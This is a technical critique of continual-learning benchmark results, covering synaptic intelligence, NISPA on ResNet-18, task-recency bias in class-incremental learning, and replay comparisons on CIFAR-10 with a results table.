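The figures for synaptic intelligence can't be right either. On 50 tasks with the task known, its average accuracy is 24.60% and its backward transfer is −78.90 points. By the formula above, its average accuracy just after learning each task would be 24.60 + 0.98 × 78.90 = 101.9%. The weight penalties may well have done badly on ImageNet, but these numbers don't show how much of that was due to forgetting.

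NISPA's results are also odd, because its protection of old neurons should keep backward transfer at zero when the task is known. Vahedifar and colleagues report −8.75 points for 10 tasks, −12.30 for 20 and −18.60 for 50, without explaining why. The most likely cause is the network, ResNet-18. Gurbuz and Dovrolis designed NISPA for plain stacks of layers. ResNet-18 has skip connections, which NISPA can't cut, and normally uses batch normalisation, whose running averages change with new data.

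The implementation may also differ from the original. Vahedifar and colleagues tuned a setting called $s$ and a regularisation strength, but not the phase length, the permitted drop in accuracy or the schedule that NISPA normally uses. If $s$ is the share of connections removed, their choice of 0.5 left the network with half its connections, whereas Gurbuz and Dovrolis recommend keeping 5% to 20%.

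This forgetting accounts for most of NISPA's deficit. With 10 tasks, its accuracy just after learning each task is 54.7% by the formula, only three points below SNV's 57.8%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how NISPA would perform in a network where its protection holds.

### Why protected features are not enough

Class-incremental testing also requires a network to distinguish between classes from different tasks. *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (2019) gives an example in which the first task is to tell white cats from black cats, and the second is to tell white dogs from black dogs. A network can solve both by detecting colour. Freezing the colour detectors preserves both tasks perfectly, but the network can't tell a white cat from a white dog, because neither task required it to. The paper discusses weight penalties, but the example applies equally to freezing.

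*A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) splits the problem into two parts. For an image $x$,

$$P(\text{class}\mid x)=P(\text{class}\mid x,\ \text{task})\times P(\text{task}\mid x)$$

Isolation protects the first factor, the only one that task-incremental testing measures. The paper proves that doing well on both factors is necessary and sufficient for doing well in class-incremental testing.

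Training on one task at a time leaves the second factor almost unconstrained. Suppose the head for cats and dogs outputs 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" on a picture of a cat. The softmax, the usual way of turning outputs into probabilities, makes "cat" 88% likely. It depends only on the difference between the outputs, so 13 and 11 would give the same probability, and training on this task doesn't fix their overall level. If a later head for cows and horses outputs 5 for "cow" on the same picture, the network predicts "cow". Training on the second task doesn't discourage this, because that task contains no cats.

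The errors tend to favour new classes, a pattern that the survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) calls task-recency bias. This bias may partly explain why SNV's accuracy after ten ImageNet tasks was 65.6% on the newest task and 21.2% on the oldest.

SNV scored 57.82% when the task was known and 39.42% when it wasn't. If the same network produced both scores, it got about a third fewer answers right without the task label. Competition between classes is one cause, and another may be that the system can't switch on the right mask without knowing the task.

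One remedy is to give each task an out-of-distribution detector, which can reject images from outside the task. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023) combines protected sub-networks with such detectors, so the system can compare how strongly each task's detector accepts an image before it picks a class.

Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that an ordinary detector ignores useful information. A class-incremental system has information about the other tasks it has learned and may have stored some of their images, so the paper's method uses both to predict which task an image belongs to. Selective Backpropagation instead compares an image's features with a stored average for each class, but this still needs features that separate the classes.

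### NISPA with stored images

Gurbuz and Dovrolis compared their class-incremental version of NISPA, which replays a few stored images per class, with four other replay methods. They tested those methods both on networks randomly pruned to the same number of weights as NISPA's and on unpruned (dense) networks. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for three methods. Joint training reached 80%.

| Method | 10 images per class | 50 | 100 |
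|---|---|---|---|
| NISPA with replay | 38% | 51% | 57% |
| iCaRL, pruned | 40% | 47% | 30% |
| iCaRL, dense | 55% | 57% | 58% |
| Plain replay, pruned | 19% | 22% | 33% |
| Plain replay, dense | 22% | 22% | 41% |

Gurbuz and Dovrolis compared NISPA with other methods on three sequences of tasks, with three amounts of storage for each. NISPA came first in six of the nine cases when the other methods used pruned networks, but in only one when they used dense networks.

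Gurbuz and Dovrolis consider it unfair to compare NISPA with methods that use dense networks, because those networks have up to ten times as many weights. But randomly pruning the networks also puts the other methods at a disadvantage, since they weren't designed for sparse networks. With 100 images per class, pruning cut iCaRL's accuracy from 58% to 30%. A fairer test would give the other methods narrower dense networks with as many weights as NISPA has.
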